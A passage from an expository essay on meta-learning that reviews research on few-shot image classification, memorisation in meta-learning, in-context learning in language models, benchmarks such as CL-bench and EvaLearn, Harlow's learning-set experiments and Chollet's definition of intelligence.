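| Nothing; examples vote, using an untrained network | 32.9% | 43.2% |

The last row, from the same experiments on miniImageNet, shows how much the outer loop contributed. An untrained network's random features still carry enough information about colours and shapes to beat the 20% expected from guessing. Training on many tasks added 15 points with one example and 19 with five. That gain, along with the higher scores when five examples are given instead of one, meets Thrun and Pratt's criterion for learning to learn. The stricter definition, which requires the learning algorithm itself to change, is harder to apply. The voting rule, which Raghu and colleagues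 wrote by hand, is the same in the last two rows, and training improved only the features it uses.

MAML was probably not unusual in this respect. Raghu and colleagues point to Matching Networks, an earlier method that can process all the examples of a task jointly before classifying anything, which would let the network tailor its features to the task. With one example per class on miniImageNet, accuracy was 44.2% with joint processing and 41.2% when the network processed each example separately.

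### An ordinary classifier with a new last layer

If success on few-shot tasks comes mostly from good features, it may be possible to learn those features without meta-learning. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network in the ordinary way to classify images from all the training classes at once (64 classes in miniImageNet). They then discarded the last layer, froze the rest, and used it to turn each image into a list of features, called an *embedding*. For each new task, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the embeddings of the few labelled examples.

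On miniImageNet this gave 62.0% accuracy with one example per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, one of the best meta-learning methods then available, scored 62.6% and 78.6% with nearly the same network, so the two were about equal. On tieredImageNet, a larger collection whose test classes come from different broad categories than its training classes, the ordinary method led more clearly, with 69.7% to MetaOptNet's 66.0% with one example per class.

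Tian and colleagues improved their result with *self-distillation*, training a second copy of the network to match the first one's graded outputs as well as the correct labels. Those outputs contain information that a label lacks, such as that a white goat looks more like a brown horse than an airplane. The second copy reached 64.8% and 82.1% on miniImageNet, ahead of every meta-learning method in their comparison.

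Even training without labels gave similar results. With five examples per class, networks trained by two label-free methods reached 73.0% and 73.9% accuracy, while the same kind of network trained with labels reached 73.8%. A network that has never had to solve a classification task, let alone a few-shot one, can therefore be about as well prepared for this test as one trained with labels.

This method still does some learning from the examples. When Tian and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with a rule that copies the label of the nearest example, accuracy with five examples fell from 78.3% to 70.0%. So it matters how the system uses the examples, but here logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no meta-learning, used them well. Adapting more of the network did not help. With a different, wider network, fixed features gave 61.1% accuracy with one example, while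 earlier researchers who also fine-tuned the network on the examples had reported 57.7%.

The two groups got different results from ordinary training. When Raghu and colleagues trained a network on all the classes at once and applied the voting rule to its features, they got 39.7% with one example, well below the 48.4% from MAML's features. Tian and colleagues got 55.3% from ordinary training, also with a small four-layer network. Their classifier was better than the voting rule, but that probably explains only part of the gap between 39.7% and 55.3%, because replacing the nearest-example rule with logistic regression had gained them only about 2 points in the one-example test. The rest probably comes from the details of training. The fine-tuning result of 28.9% that MAML beat in 2017 was also very low by later standards, so some of the apparent advantage of meta-learning came from comparing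 it with weak alternatives.

Tian and colleagues suggest that their method works so well on these collections because the training tasks fit together into one larger classification problem. Every picture belongs to just one class, and classes from different tasks do not overlap. Features that separate all 64 classes at once will also separate any five of them. Some families of tasks, such as the sine waves, can't be merged this way. Tian and colleagues say that MAML might still be the better choice in areas such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

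### When a system can ignore its examples

A few-shot test is meant to measure learning from the $K$ examples, but a system can do well on its training tasks without using those examples. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the *memorisation problem*. It arises when one fixed function can solve all the training tasks.

In one experiment, each task is a different object, such as a particular sofa or aeroplane, and the system has to estimate how far the object has turned from its standard position. It gets 15 pictures labelled with the correct angles and must then estimate the angle in new pictures. For an unfamiliar object, it needs the labelled pictures, because nothing else shows which position is standard. But there were only 50 training objects, so a network can learn to recognise each one, remember its standard position, and work out the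 angle from the new picture alone. It then has a low error on all the training tasks, even for pictures it has not seen before, but it fails on a new object because it has not learned to use the labelled pictures.

This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a network remembers individual training pictures and fails on new pictures from the same task. Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation by the condition

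$$I(\hat{y}^*; \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0.$$

Here $x^*$ is the new picture, $\hat{y}^*$ is the system's answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled examples, and $\theta$ is the weights. The condition means that the examples carry no further information about the system's answer once we know the picture and the weights.

Researchers had been avoiding the problem on Omniglot and miniImageNet by reshuffling the labels between tasks. Suppose a cat has label 1 and a dog label 2 in one training task, and the labels are swapped in another. No fixed function from pictures to labels can be right in both tasks, so the system has to use the examples to find out which label the cat has now. If it ignores them in a five-class task, it will be right about 20% of the time, however well it recognises cats.

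Yin and colleagues gave every class a permanent label to see what the shuffling contributed. In tests with twenty new Omniglot characters and one example of each, MAML's accuracy fell from about 95% with shuffled labels to 7.8%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. On miniImageNet, with five new classes and one example of each, accuracy fell to 26.3%. The networks were already very accurate on their *training* tasks before any adaptation, as one would expect if they had memorised the labels.

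Reshuffling is not always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends medicines based on a patient's symptoms and past responses to treatment. Each patient is a task, and nobody can assign medicines to symptoms at random. For such cases they propose penalizing the information that certain weights store about the training tasks, so that the network has to get it from the examples instead. With permanent labels, the penalty raised MAML's accuracy from 7.8% to 83.3% on Omniglot and from 26.3% to 43.6% on miniImageNet. It also cut the squared error on the rotated objects by more than half. On miniImageNet, however, copying the label of the nearest example gave 41.1%, so the network did only slightly better than this simple rule.

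*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) treats label shuffling as one case of a more general technique, in which trainers randomly change the tasks so that the same input has different correct answers in different tasks. With the rotated objects, for instance, they could choose a random angle for each task and add it to every answer in that task. A network would then need the examples to infer the added angle, even for a familiar object.

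Shuffling the labels makes the system use the examples, but it doesn't require the system to learn much from them. A network that can already recognise all 64 training classes of miniImageNet only needs to learn how the five classes in each training task are numbered. There are 120 ways to number them, so the examples have to supply about seven bits. This helps explain how a network can be trained on thousands of tasks and still adapt little more than its last layer. New classes require more, since the system must also learn what they look like, but if its features already separate them, one or two examples may be enough.

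Testers can check for memorisation by scoring the system before giving it any examples, or by swapping two labels in the examples and seeing whether its answers change to match. Similar checks are useful for language models, whose training data may have included a supposedly new task.

### Pictures unlike the training pictures

In the standard tests, the new classes come from the same collection as the old ones, which favours feature reuse. A harder test uses a different kind of picture for the new classes. A system with a general ability to learn should cope better with this change than one that depends on familiar features.

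One early version of this test trained systems on miniImageNet and tested them on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019) counts only three kinds of bird among miniImageNet's 64 usual training classes, and none of the three is in CUB. Telling similar birds apart also requires finer distinctions than telling a bird from a bus. Accuracy was even lower in the opposite direction, when systems trained on birds had to classify miniImageNet's more general photographs.

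*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (2019) compared several meta-learning methods with an ordinary baseline, a network trained to classify the old classes and then given a new last layer for the new ones. On the standard tests, the baseline was competitive with the meta-learning methods when all of them used a deeper network. When the networks were trained on general photographs and tested on birds, the baseline compared favourably with every meta-learning method. *Novelty-Prepared Few-Shot Classification* (2020) reproduces some of the figures, including an accuracy of 62.0% for a modified version of the baseline and 53.1% for Matching Networks, one of the meta-learning methods, with five examples of each of five kinds of bird.

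A possible explanation is that meta-learning adapts a system to the kind of task it trained on, as it did with the insect network. A new last layer has not been adapted this way, although the features beneath it come from training. But the modified baseline also had a large advantage without a change of domain. On miniImageNet, with twenty new classes per test instead of five, it scored 50.9% with five examples per class, against 36.8% for Matching Networks. Better features may therefore account for much of its lead on birds.

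Triantafillou and colleagues built a broader test, Meta-Dataset, from ten image collections, including aircraft, fungi, textures, traffic signs, quick sketches and ordinary photographs. The number of classes and examples varies between tasks. Tian and colleagues trained their ordinary network on only one of the ten, a large set of photographs, and fitted a logistic regression for each new task. They compared it on each collection with the best earlier result from seven methods and three kinds of network. Their average was 68.0%, against 60.9% for the earlier results, and they were ahead on every collection except aircraft, where they had 63.1% against 68.7%. Their lead was under two points on Omniglot's handwritten characters but about seven on the fungi images, which look more like the training photographs.

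Guo and colleagues moved further from ordinary photographs, with test sets of diseased crops, satellite images, skin conditions and chest X-rays. *Self-Supervised Learning For Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) uses the same test sets. A photograph of a leaf still has much in common with the training pictures, but a satellite image lacks ordinary perspective, and a chest X-ray lacks perspective, colour and everyday objects. In their comparison, too, plain fine-tuning did better on average than the meta-learning methods.

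These results count against the idea that meta-learning on photographs had produced a general ability to learn new visual tasks. The meta-learning systems may still have learned something transferable, since Matching Networks scored far above chance on unfamiliar birds. But they had no advantage over ordinary training, so there is little reason to credit their scores to a special way of learning.

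### Whether reused features count as learning to learn

One reply is that reusing features is a legitimate way to learn faster. A doctor who has examined thousands of X-rays will recognise a new disease from fewer examples than a beginner, partly because she already knows what to look for. Baxter's theory of learning to learn also allows for this, as his handwriting example shows. If the claim is only that a system needs fewer examples because of its earlier training, reused features support it.

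The reply gives less support to the claim that the system will keep learning quickly when its features no longer fit the task. Features that detect fur and wheels are of little use for reading X-rays, and a system that can only add a new last layer cannot replace them. Predicting how a system will do on such tasks requires knowing whether its earlier layers can adapt too.

Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, argue that the standard image datasets never required this ability, so it is unsurprising that MAML did not develop it. They built artificial tasks in which the network has to reproduce an unknown curve generated by a small neural network with random weights. They varied the weights in the generating network's early layers more than those in its last layer, so that the tasks differ mainly in the features they need.

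They measured change as one minus the canonical correlation similarity, so a higher number means adaptation altered the features more. For miniImageNet, they took a value of $0.10 \pm 0.02$ from Raghu and colleagues. On their own tasks, the value was above 0.12 in every experiment, across more than sixteen versions, and about 0.36 in one set of 200 tasks. MAML can therefore change the body of a network substantially when the training tasks require it.

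But a large change in the features isn't necessarily useful. The features also changed a lot in networks that did well on their 200 training tasks and progressively worse on new ones. This overfitting disappeared when Miranda and colleagues trained on an unlimited supply of sine waves, where adaptation changed the features even more, by about 0.44. Taking 32 inner steps instead of one made little difference to the features or the error. A freezing experiment is a better test of whether a change was needed, because it measures how much accuracy the network loses without it.

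Miranda and colleagues also describe BOIL, a method by Oh and colleagues that is close to the reverse of ANIL. Its inner updates change only the body, not the head. BOIL beat MAML on standard few-shot tests and on some tests that switched to a different image collection. ANIL and BOIL can both do well on miniImageNet, though ANIL keeps its features and BOIL changes them, so we can't tell from the score alone which of these a system did.

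### Since then

Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used networks that are tiny by today's standards. Hoppmann and Scholz place MAML near the start of a longer history. Systems with a memory, such as RL², appeared around the same time and adapt to a new task through their internal activity, as the insect network does. Later versions replaced the older kind of memory with the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The history leads up to Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a reinforcement learning system trained on a very wide range of tasks. An automated process selects suitable tasks as the agent improves.

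Hoppmann and Scholz also observe that large general-purpose models increasingly show behaviour that once required special meta-learning methods. They think it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning. The freezing experiment that worked for MAML doesn't help with a model that adapts through its memory or its prompt, because all of the model's weights are already frozen while it adapts.

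## Learning from examples in a prompt: a new task learned or a known one recognised

Researchers can test how much a language model learns from the examples in its prompt by changing the examples and seeing how its answers change. Suppose a prompt contains eight film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a ninth without a label. The model could work out from the eight examples how the labels match the reviews. But its training data included a huge number of film reviews, so it could also recognise the familiar task of judging whether the reviewer liked the film. It would then need the examples only to identify the task, and some of their labels could be wrong without making its answers much less accurate.

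Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these two abilities *task recognition* and *task learning*. Let $x_i$ be the inputs in the examples and $y_i$ their labels. A model that relies on task recognition alone satisfies

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

The model gives the same answer whether it is given input-label pairs or a list of inputs and a separate list of labels, so it does not use the pairing. This is a milder fault than the memorisation that Yin and colleagues found in image classifiers, where the examples made no difference at all.

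A language model's fixed weights don't rule out task learning, as the insect network showed. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also proves that adjusting a model's parameters for each case can be mathematically equivalent to keeping them fixed and using the context to change the computation. The proof assumes fixed features, as in the image classifiers that changed only their last layer. Under its assumptions, both approaches are a form of ridge regression, a standard statistical method.

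### A memoriser and a learner

A problem with one unknown number is enough to show the difference between recognising a task and learning one. Each example is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$ with $y = wx + \text{noise}$, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. A task is one value of $w$, which the system has to estimate. Here every $x$ is 1, so each $y$ is a noisy reading of $w$.

One predictor, the *memoriser*, has stored two tasks, $w = 1$ and $w = 2$, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Another, the *learner*, allows $w$ to be any number and starts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Both then apply Bayes' rule. After $n$ observations that add up to $S$, their estimates are

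$$\hat{w}_{\text{memoriser}} = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S - 1.5n)}}, \qquad \hat{w}_{\text{learner}} = \frac{S}{n+1}.$$

| Observations | True $w$ | Memoriser | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of $y = 2$ | 2 | 1.99 | 1.80 |
| One of $y = 3$ | 3 | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| Two of $y = 3$ | 3 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| Nine of $y = 3$ | 3 | 2.00 | 2.70 |

The memoriser does better on the familiar task because it only has to choose between two values. A tester who used only $w = 1$ and $w = 2$ would conclude that it was the better system. On the unfamiliar task, it settles on 2, the closest value it has stored, and further examples only make it more certain. A single example doesn't reveal this, because after one observation of $y = 3$ the memoriser is closer to the truth than the learner, whose starting assumption pulls its estimate towards 0. The test therefore needs enough examples as well as a new task.

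The choice of new task also matters. If nine observations averaged exactly 1.5, the memoriser would give its two stored values equal weight and estimate 1.5, while the learner would estimate 1.35.

Both predictors make inferences in the same way and differ only in which tasks they allow for, so I think of recognition and learning as two ends of a scale. A memoriser with a thousand closely spaced values of $w$ would be almost impossible to distinguish from the learner, and the name "memoriser" would be slightly misleading.

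### How many training tasks it takes

Raventós, Paul and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem with small transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task is a list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. Each example consists of eight random numbers, $\mathbf{x}$, and a target $y = \mathbf{w}^\mathsf{T}\mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The transformer reads up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each target from the examples before it.

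Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew $M$ tasks from a normal distribution and generated every training sequence from one of these tasks. They varied $M$ up to about a million while keeping the number of sequences at 128 million. They then tested the transformer on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

For this problem they could calculate the best possible predictor of each kind. The memoriser that knows only the $M$ training tasks takes a weighted average of them, with the weight of task $i$ proportional to

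$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\mathsf{T}} \mathbf{x}_j)^2\right),$$

so tasks that fit the examples badly count for almost nothing. The best predictor for the whole normal distribution is ridge regression,

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (\mathbf{X}^\mathsf{T}\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{X}^\mathsf{T}\mathbf{y},$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ hold the examples so far. With one unknown number, unit noise and every $x$ equal to 1, this becomes the learner's $S/(n+1)$.

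With up to about $2^6 = 64$ training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched the memoriser's. The transformer did as well as possible on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. Above 64 tasks, it began to outperform the memoriser on new tasks, and its error approached that of ridge regression as the number of training tasks $M$ grew.

Raventós and colleagues found a second, sharper change when they trained the transformer on more sequences from the same tasks. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000), the extra training made it more specialised in those tasks. Above the threshold, the extra training unexpectedly moved its predictions closer to ridge regression, including on tasks absent from its training. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the number of training steps or the number of sequences per step. In Baxter's theorem, more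 examples can't make up for a shortage of tasks, and in this experiment they could also worsen the effects of the shortage when the number of tasks was below the threshold.

The result above the threshold is surprising because training did not reward it. The memoriser has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so a transformer that behaves like ridge regression does worse on its training objective than it could. With 33,000 tasks, each one appeared nearly 4,000 times in training.

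Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer did well on new tasks only because it couldn't store so many training tasks precisely and a blurred memory of them happened to work. They built a blurred memoriser, which replaces each stored task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat it. They also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, the transformer did no better than the memoriser at these midpoints. With 1,024 it did better but fell short of ridge regression, and with about 33,000 it matched ridge regression.

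The threshold depends on the network as well as on the tasks. It was only about 2,000 to 4,000 tasks for a smaller transformer with four layers instead of eight. Making this small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, although widening the larger one did not change its threshold. A system with more capacity may need more varied training before it stops acting as a memoriser. When the small network trained on fewer tasks than its threshold, it first moved towards ridge regression and later away from it, so a test partway through training could have given a different answer from one at the end.

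Kirsch and colleagues had already shown in 2022, on a toy classification problem, that in-context learning can emerge as training tasks become more diverse. Raventós and colleagues point out that they can go further with linear regression because they can calculate both ideal predictors. This lets them show that the transformer's predictions differ from the best memoriser's, and that the improvement isn't just due to the training tasks covering the space better.

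The larger transformer still learned only a narrow skill. Every new task was linear, with weights from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. Ridge regression would have failed on examples from a curve, so matching it is no evidence that the transformer could learn curves. The threshold is also hard to apply to language models, since nobody knows how to divide internet text into tasks and count them.

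### Random, flipped and abstract labels

Testers can't calculate the ideal memoriser for a language model, but they can keep a familiar task and change its labels. In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy hardly changed. This result supported an earlier proposal by Xie and colleagues that models learn their tasks in training and use the examples only to identify the right one.

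Random labels don't remove all the correct information. In a task with two equally common labels, about half of the random ones will be correct by chance. More importantly, even a model that can learn from examples would have nothing to learn from randomly labelled ones. So the test shows how well a model can do by recognising a task without learning, but not whether it can also learn.

Flipping the labels in a prompt's examples helps distinguish learning a new task from recognising a known one. Suppose a model judges film reviews correctly 90% of the time, and every example in the prompt labels good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". Scored by the flipped labels, the model will get about 10% if it only recognises the task and up to 90% if it learns the new labelling. Wei and colleagues used flipped labels in 2023. Pan and colleagues describe Wei's overall results as similar to their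 own, but say they also showed that instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) strengthened models' existing associations more than it improved task learning. An instruction-tuned model may therefore be more likely to keep to a label's usual meaning.

A low score on flipped labels could also mean that the model treated the examples as mistakes. Pan and colleagues avoided this conflict with labels that have no usual meaning in the task. They took 16 classification datasets, covering sentiment, toxic language, the topic or stance of a text, and whether one sentence implies or paraphrases another. Each test had three versions:

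- the correct labels, with ordinary wording around them;
- random labels, with the same wording;
- abstract labels, such as 0 and 1, with no wording that revealed the task.

They reassigned the abstract labels for each prompt because even "0" was slightly associated with "negative". This is the same precaution as reshuffling the labels between image tasks.

The models came from three families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, and ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy was about the same at every size. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, scored about 10 points above guessing. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large ones improved with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with abstract labels as with the correct ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved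 with more examples but still did worse with abstract labels than with the correct ones.

These results help explain why Min and colleagues found so little effect, since most of their experiments used 16 examples and models with at most 13 billion parameters. Small models could already recognise a known task, but only larger ones learned from the pairs.

The abstract labels required little learning, though. A large model may already distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and need only one bit of information from the examples, namely which group is labelled 0. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might match the examples to concepts from its training in this way, and that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Their results across datasets fit this explanation, since abstract labels worked better for sentiment than for the harder problem of deciding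 whether one sentence implies another, where large models gained less from additional examples.

One could make the test harder by dividing the reviews in an unfamiliar way, such as by whether the second sentence is longer than the first. A model would still need the concepts "sentence" and "longer", just as a person would. As with the two predictors above, the question is how different the new task is from those the model already knows.

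Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked the two abilities, recognising a known task and learning a new one, throughout training and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the model did at in-context learning overall. A single score for in-context learning can therefore hide a change in the balance between them.

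### New knowledge in the prompt

The label tests date from 2022 to 2024 and used models much weaker than today's. In newer tests, the prompt supplies knowledge that the model is unlikely to have been trained on. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built one such test, CL-bench. It has 1,899 problems that depend on 500 *contexts*, which are documents such as manuals, legal codes or tables of measurements. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words), and the longest has 65,000. Experts spent around 20 hours on each context and its problems.

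The problems fall into four groups. In the first, the model needs specialist knowledge from the context, for example to settle a dispute under the laws of an invented country. In the second, it applies a new system of rules, such as a programming language that nobody has used before. In the third, it carries out a procedure, and in the fourth, it finds a pattern in data or works within a simulated environment.

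To prevent models from relying on prior knowledge alone, the experts invented material, altered real material, and used obscure or very recent material. Altered material works somewhat like a flipped label. If a context changes a scientific definition, a model that keeps to the usual definition will answer incorrectly.

As a check, Dou and colleagues also removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the best model in their comparison, solved only 0.9% of these, compared with 23.7% of the full collection with the contexts. Almost all of its successes must therefore have depended on the contexts.

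But depending on a document is not quite the same as learning something new from it. One grading criterion requires an answer to repeat a figure for the budget of *Star Wars: The Force Awakens* from one of the supplied sources, which put the cost at $447 million after deductions and $533 million before them. A model might know a good deal about the film's finances and still fail this criterion without the source. Because an answer must meet every criterion, missing one such detail makes a mostly correct answer fail. The share of individual criteria that the model met without the contexts would better measure how much it already knew.

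Dou and colleagues tested ten leading models of the time, which scored 17.2% on average. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1%, and GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, below the older GPT-5.1. They give no human score for comparison, explaining that the experts who wrote the material already know the answers and that other people may lack the background to follow it.

The low scores partly reflect the strict grading. Each problem has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and another language model checks the answers against them. A model that had a 92% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria, independently of the others, would meet all of them only 24% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but a score near 24% is compatible with meeting most of them. *ContextGuard* (2026) likewise notes that a model can follow the main line of reasoning and fail on a few scattered requirements.

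In one problem, GPT-5.2 had to use data on an electron's path to calculate the angle at which the electron entered a magnetic field. It calculated the correct angle but failed because it did not justify its assumption about the field's direction or state the units of the position variables. Format errors appeared in about 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers.

Other failures bear more directly on learning. About 55% of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored relevant parts of the context, and about 62% misapplied something in it (one answer can have several faults). In a problem about delivery drones, a user asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to bypass the safety checks with a command that did not exist. The model correctly refused because the manual listed no such command, but its alternative plan left out the manual's mandatory request for airspace clearance and the details of the delivery.

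Models also did much worse on problems with longer contexts. Most solved roughly 25% to 35% of the problems with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000. A model may therefore fail a problem because it cannot keep track of a long document, even if it would have learned the new rule easily from a single page.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examines where the information needed for CL-bench comes from. It traced 95.5% of 17,502 "specification items", roughly the separate requirements behind a correct answer, to the problem or its context. Explicit statements accounted for 71.6% of all the items and implicit examples for only 2.0%. Most of the test therefore involves finding and using information stated outright. This is still learning, but it resembles learning a new board game by reading the rules rather than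 by working them out from watching others play.

The fourth group of problems comes closer to discovery, and models did worse on it, averaging 11.8%. Dou and colleagues conclude that finding a rule is harder than applying one. Results varied within the group, though. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the problems with experimental data, which is higher than its overall score, but only 16.8% of those with observational data. The group also includes simulated environments, which were especially hard and involve more than inferring a rule.

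Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge in their test is new, but the model already has the ability to reason with it. This resembles the way image classifiers reuse features. A system that could reliably master an unfamiliar legal code in a few minutes would still be impressive, but even a perfect score would not show whether the model could acquire a new way of reasoning.

The later *CL-bench Life* (2026) extends the same idea to everyday material, such as disorderly group chats and fragments of people's records. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its 405 problems, and the average was 13.8%. *CLBench-V* (2026) adds images and divides its problems into three levels: finding the relevant evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge. This division should make failures easier to interpret, because when a model fails to find the relevant part of a diagram, we can infer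 little about whether it could have learned from it.

### Getting better over successive problems

The tests so far have measured whether a model can learn one thing from its prompt. A prompt can also contain a series of problems, and a model that has learned to learn might do better on the later ones. It matters whether the problems belong to one task or several. In Thrun and Pratt's criterion, more problems from one task raise $m$, the number of examples of that task, while several complete tasks raise $n$, the number of tasks.

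The worked case above can illustrate the second kind of improvement. Suppose a prompt contains many observations from each of five tasks, all with $w$ close to 3, and then one observation of $y = 3$ from a sixth. The learner described earlier starts every task from the same assumption, so it estimates $w$ as 1.5 for the sixth task. A system that had learned from the first five tasks that $w$ is usually near 3 would estimate about 3. It would have improved its starting assumption within the prompt, with no change to its weights.

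*EvaLearn* (2025), a test suite from some of the researchers who later built CL-bench, gives models 182 series of seven related problems. In one series, the problems are sliding-tile puzzles that differ in grid size, starting position and tile symbols. Such a series is closer to several items of one task than to several tasks, so improvement across it would be evidence of learning within a task.

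After each problem, the model received its own solution, a correct solution and detailed feedback, and kept all of this in its prompt for the next one. Its performance was compared with that of the same model solving each problem separately. Of nine models, five scored higher with the accumulated experience and four scored lower, though two of these changes were only a tenth of a percentage point, far too small to count. OpenAI's o3-mini gained the most, rising from 54.3% to 64.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost the most, falling from 55.7% to 46.4%. These two models had scored almost the same without the experience, so those scores did not predict how they would respond to it.

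Results also depended on the type of problem. Seven of the nine models improved at mathematics, where feedback can point to a particular wrong step, but seven got worse at writing summaries. *EvaLearn* suggests that summaries depend more on abilities from training, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. A prompt full of earlier problems may also distract a model, which would fit the effect of length on CL-bench. If so, a model can learn something from the earlier problems and still score lower, because the score reflects both the learning and the distraction.

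*EvaLearn* tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have been tested on Continual Learning Bench, which has 301 problems in six series. When Asawa and colleagues compared experienced systems with fresh ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the gain of about a quarter mentioned earlier, and GPT-5.4 gained a little under a fifth. Claude Code, a programming tool built around the same Claude model, gained no more than the plain version but cost about a quarter more to run.

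Both versions of a system are compared on the same problems, so these gains can't come from easier problems later in the series, but they could still come from remembered facts. A programmer who has spent a week on a company's code works faster partly because he knows where everything is, and he would lose that advantage at another company. To find out whether a model has also become better at learning, testers would have to move it to unfamiliar code with its earlier work still in the prompt, and see whether it needs less experience there than a fresh copy does.

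## Measuring how quickly a system learns something new

In *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949), the psychologist Harry Harlow described giving eight monkeys 344 problems of the same kind, each with a new pair of objects. On each trial, a monkey saw the two objects and could move one of them. Food was always under the same object in a pair, and Harlow varied which object was on the left so that position didn't reveal where the food was. After several trials, he moved on to the next pair.

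With each new pair of objects, a monkey can't know on the first trial which one hides the food, so it will be right about half the time. From the second trial on, it can find the food by choosing the same object again if it was right the first time and switching if it was wrong. With the first few pairs, the monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial, but they improved gradually over many more pairs. By the end of the series, they chose correctly on about 97% of second trials. A monkey that used this strategy on a share $q$ of the pairs and guessed on the rest would be right on $q + (1-q)/2$ of second trials, so 97% corresponds to using it on about 94% of the pairs.

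Success on a single pair would not have shown this, because a monkey that reliably picks the right object after twenty trials may just have formed a habit through repeated rewards, and one correct second trial could be a lucky guess. Neither explains consistent success on the second trial of many new pairs, since a habit formed with old objects doesn't help with new ones and guessing averages 50%. In the notation used earlier, Harlow measured $P(1, n)$, the performance on a new problem after one example of it and $n$ earlier problems. It rose with $n$, as Thrun and Pratt's criterion requires.

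Some of the rise may have come from the monkeys getting used to the apparatus or giving up a preference for one side. Those changes can't explain the final level, because a monkey can only reach 97% on the second trial if it uses what happened on the first. The strategy was also narrow. If the food had switched objects after every trial, a monkey that followed the strategy perfectly would have been wrong on every trial after the first.

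### Skill that developers can buy

Harlow knew how many problems his monkeys had met because he had set all of them. Nobody knows how many problems a large AI system met in training, so its scores are hard to interpret. Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or by training it on more data.

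Developers can build in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with the chess program Deep Blue, or supply more practice. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. But it could only play a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to win. Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores game situations in a table with a good move for each, then plays the move listed for the closest match. With enough practice data, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at learning the next one.

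He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Roughly, each task contributes

$$\text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}},$$

where priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts. In full, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right].$$

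Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value we place on solving it. Each $C$ is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course.

The other three terms depend on the lengths of computer programs. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and let $H(S)$ be its length.

- **Priors** ($P_T$) are the share of $S$ that the system already contains at the start.
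- **Experience** ($E_{T,C}$) is the relevant new information in the practice, also as a share of $H(S)$. A slow learner is charged again for information it failed to absorb the first time.
- **Generalisation difficulty** ($GD_{T,C}$) is the share of $S$ still missing if we combine the initial system with the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

Suppose $S$ is 100 bits long. System A starts with 40 of them, gets another 40 from practice and supplies the last 20 by generalising. Its ratio is $0.2 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.25$. System B starts with 90, gets 5 from practice and supplies the last 5, so its ratio is $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.05. The two systems end up equally skilled, but A's ratio is nearly five times as high. A system that contained all of $S$ from the start would have a ratio of zero.

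Nobody can calculate these quantities in general. To find the shortest program that does something, we would have to know which of the shorter candidates ever finish running, and no algorithm can determine that in every case. Compression software gives an upper limit on a program's length, but priors and experience are differences between two such lengths, so upper limits don't determine them. The formula also requires an average over every task in the range and a sum over every successful course of practice, and we have to choose the values $\omega_T$ ourselves.

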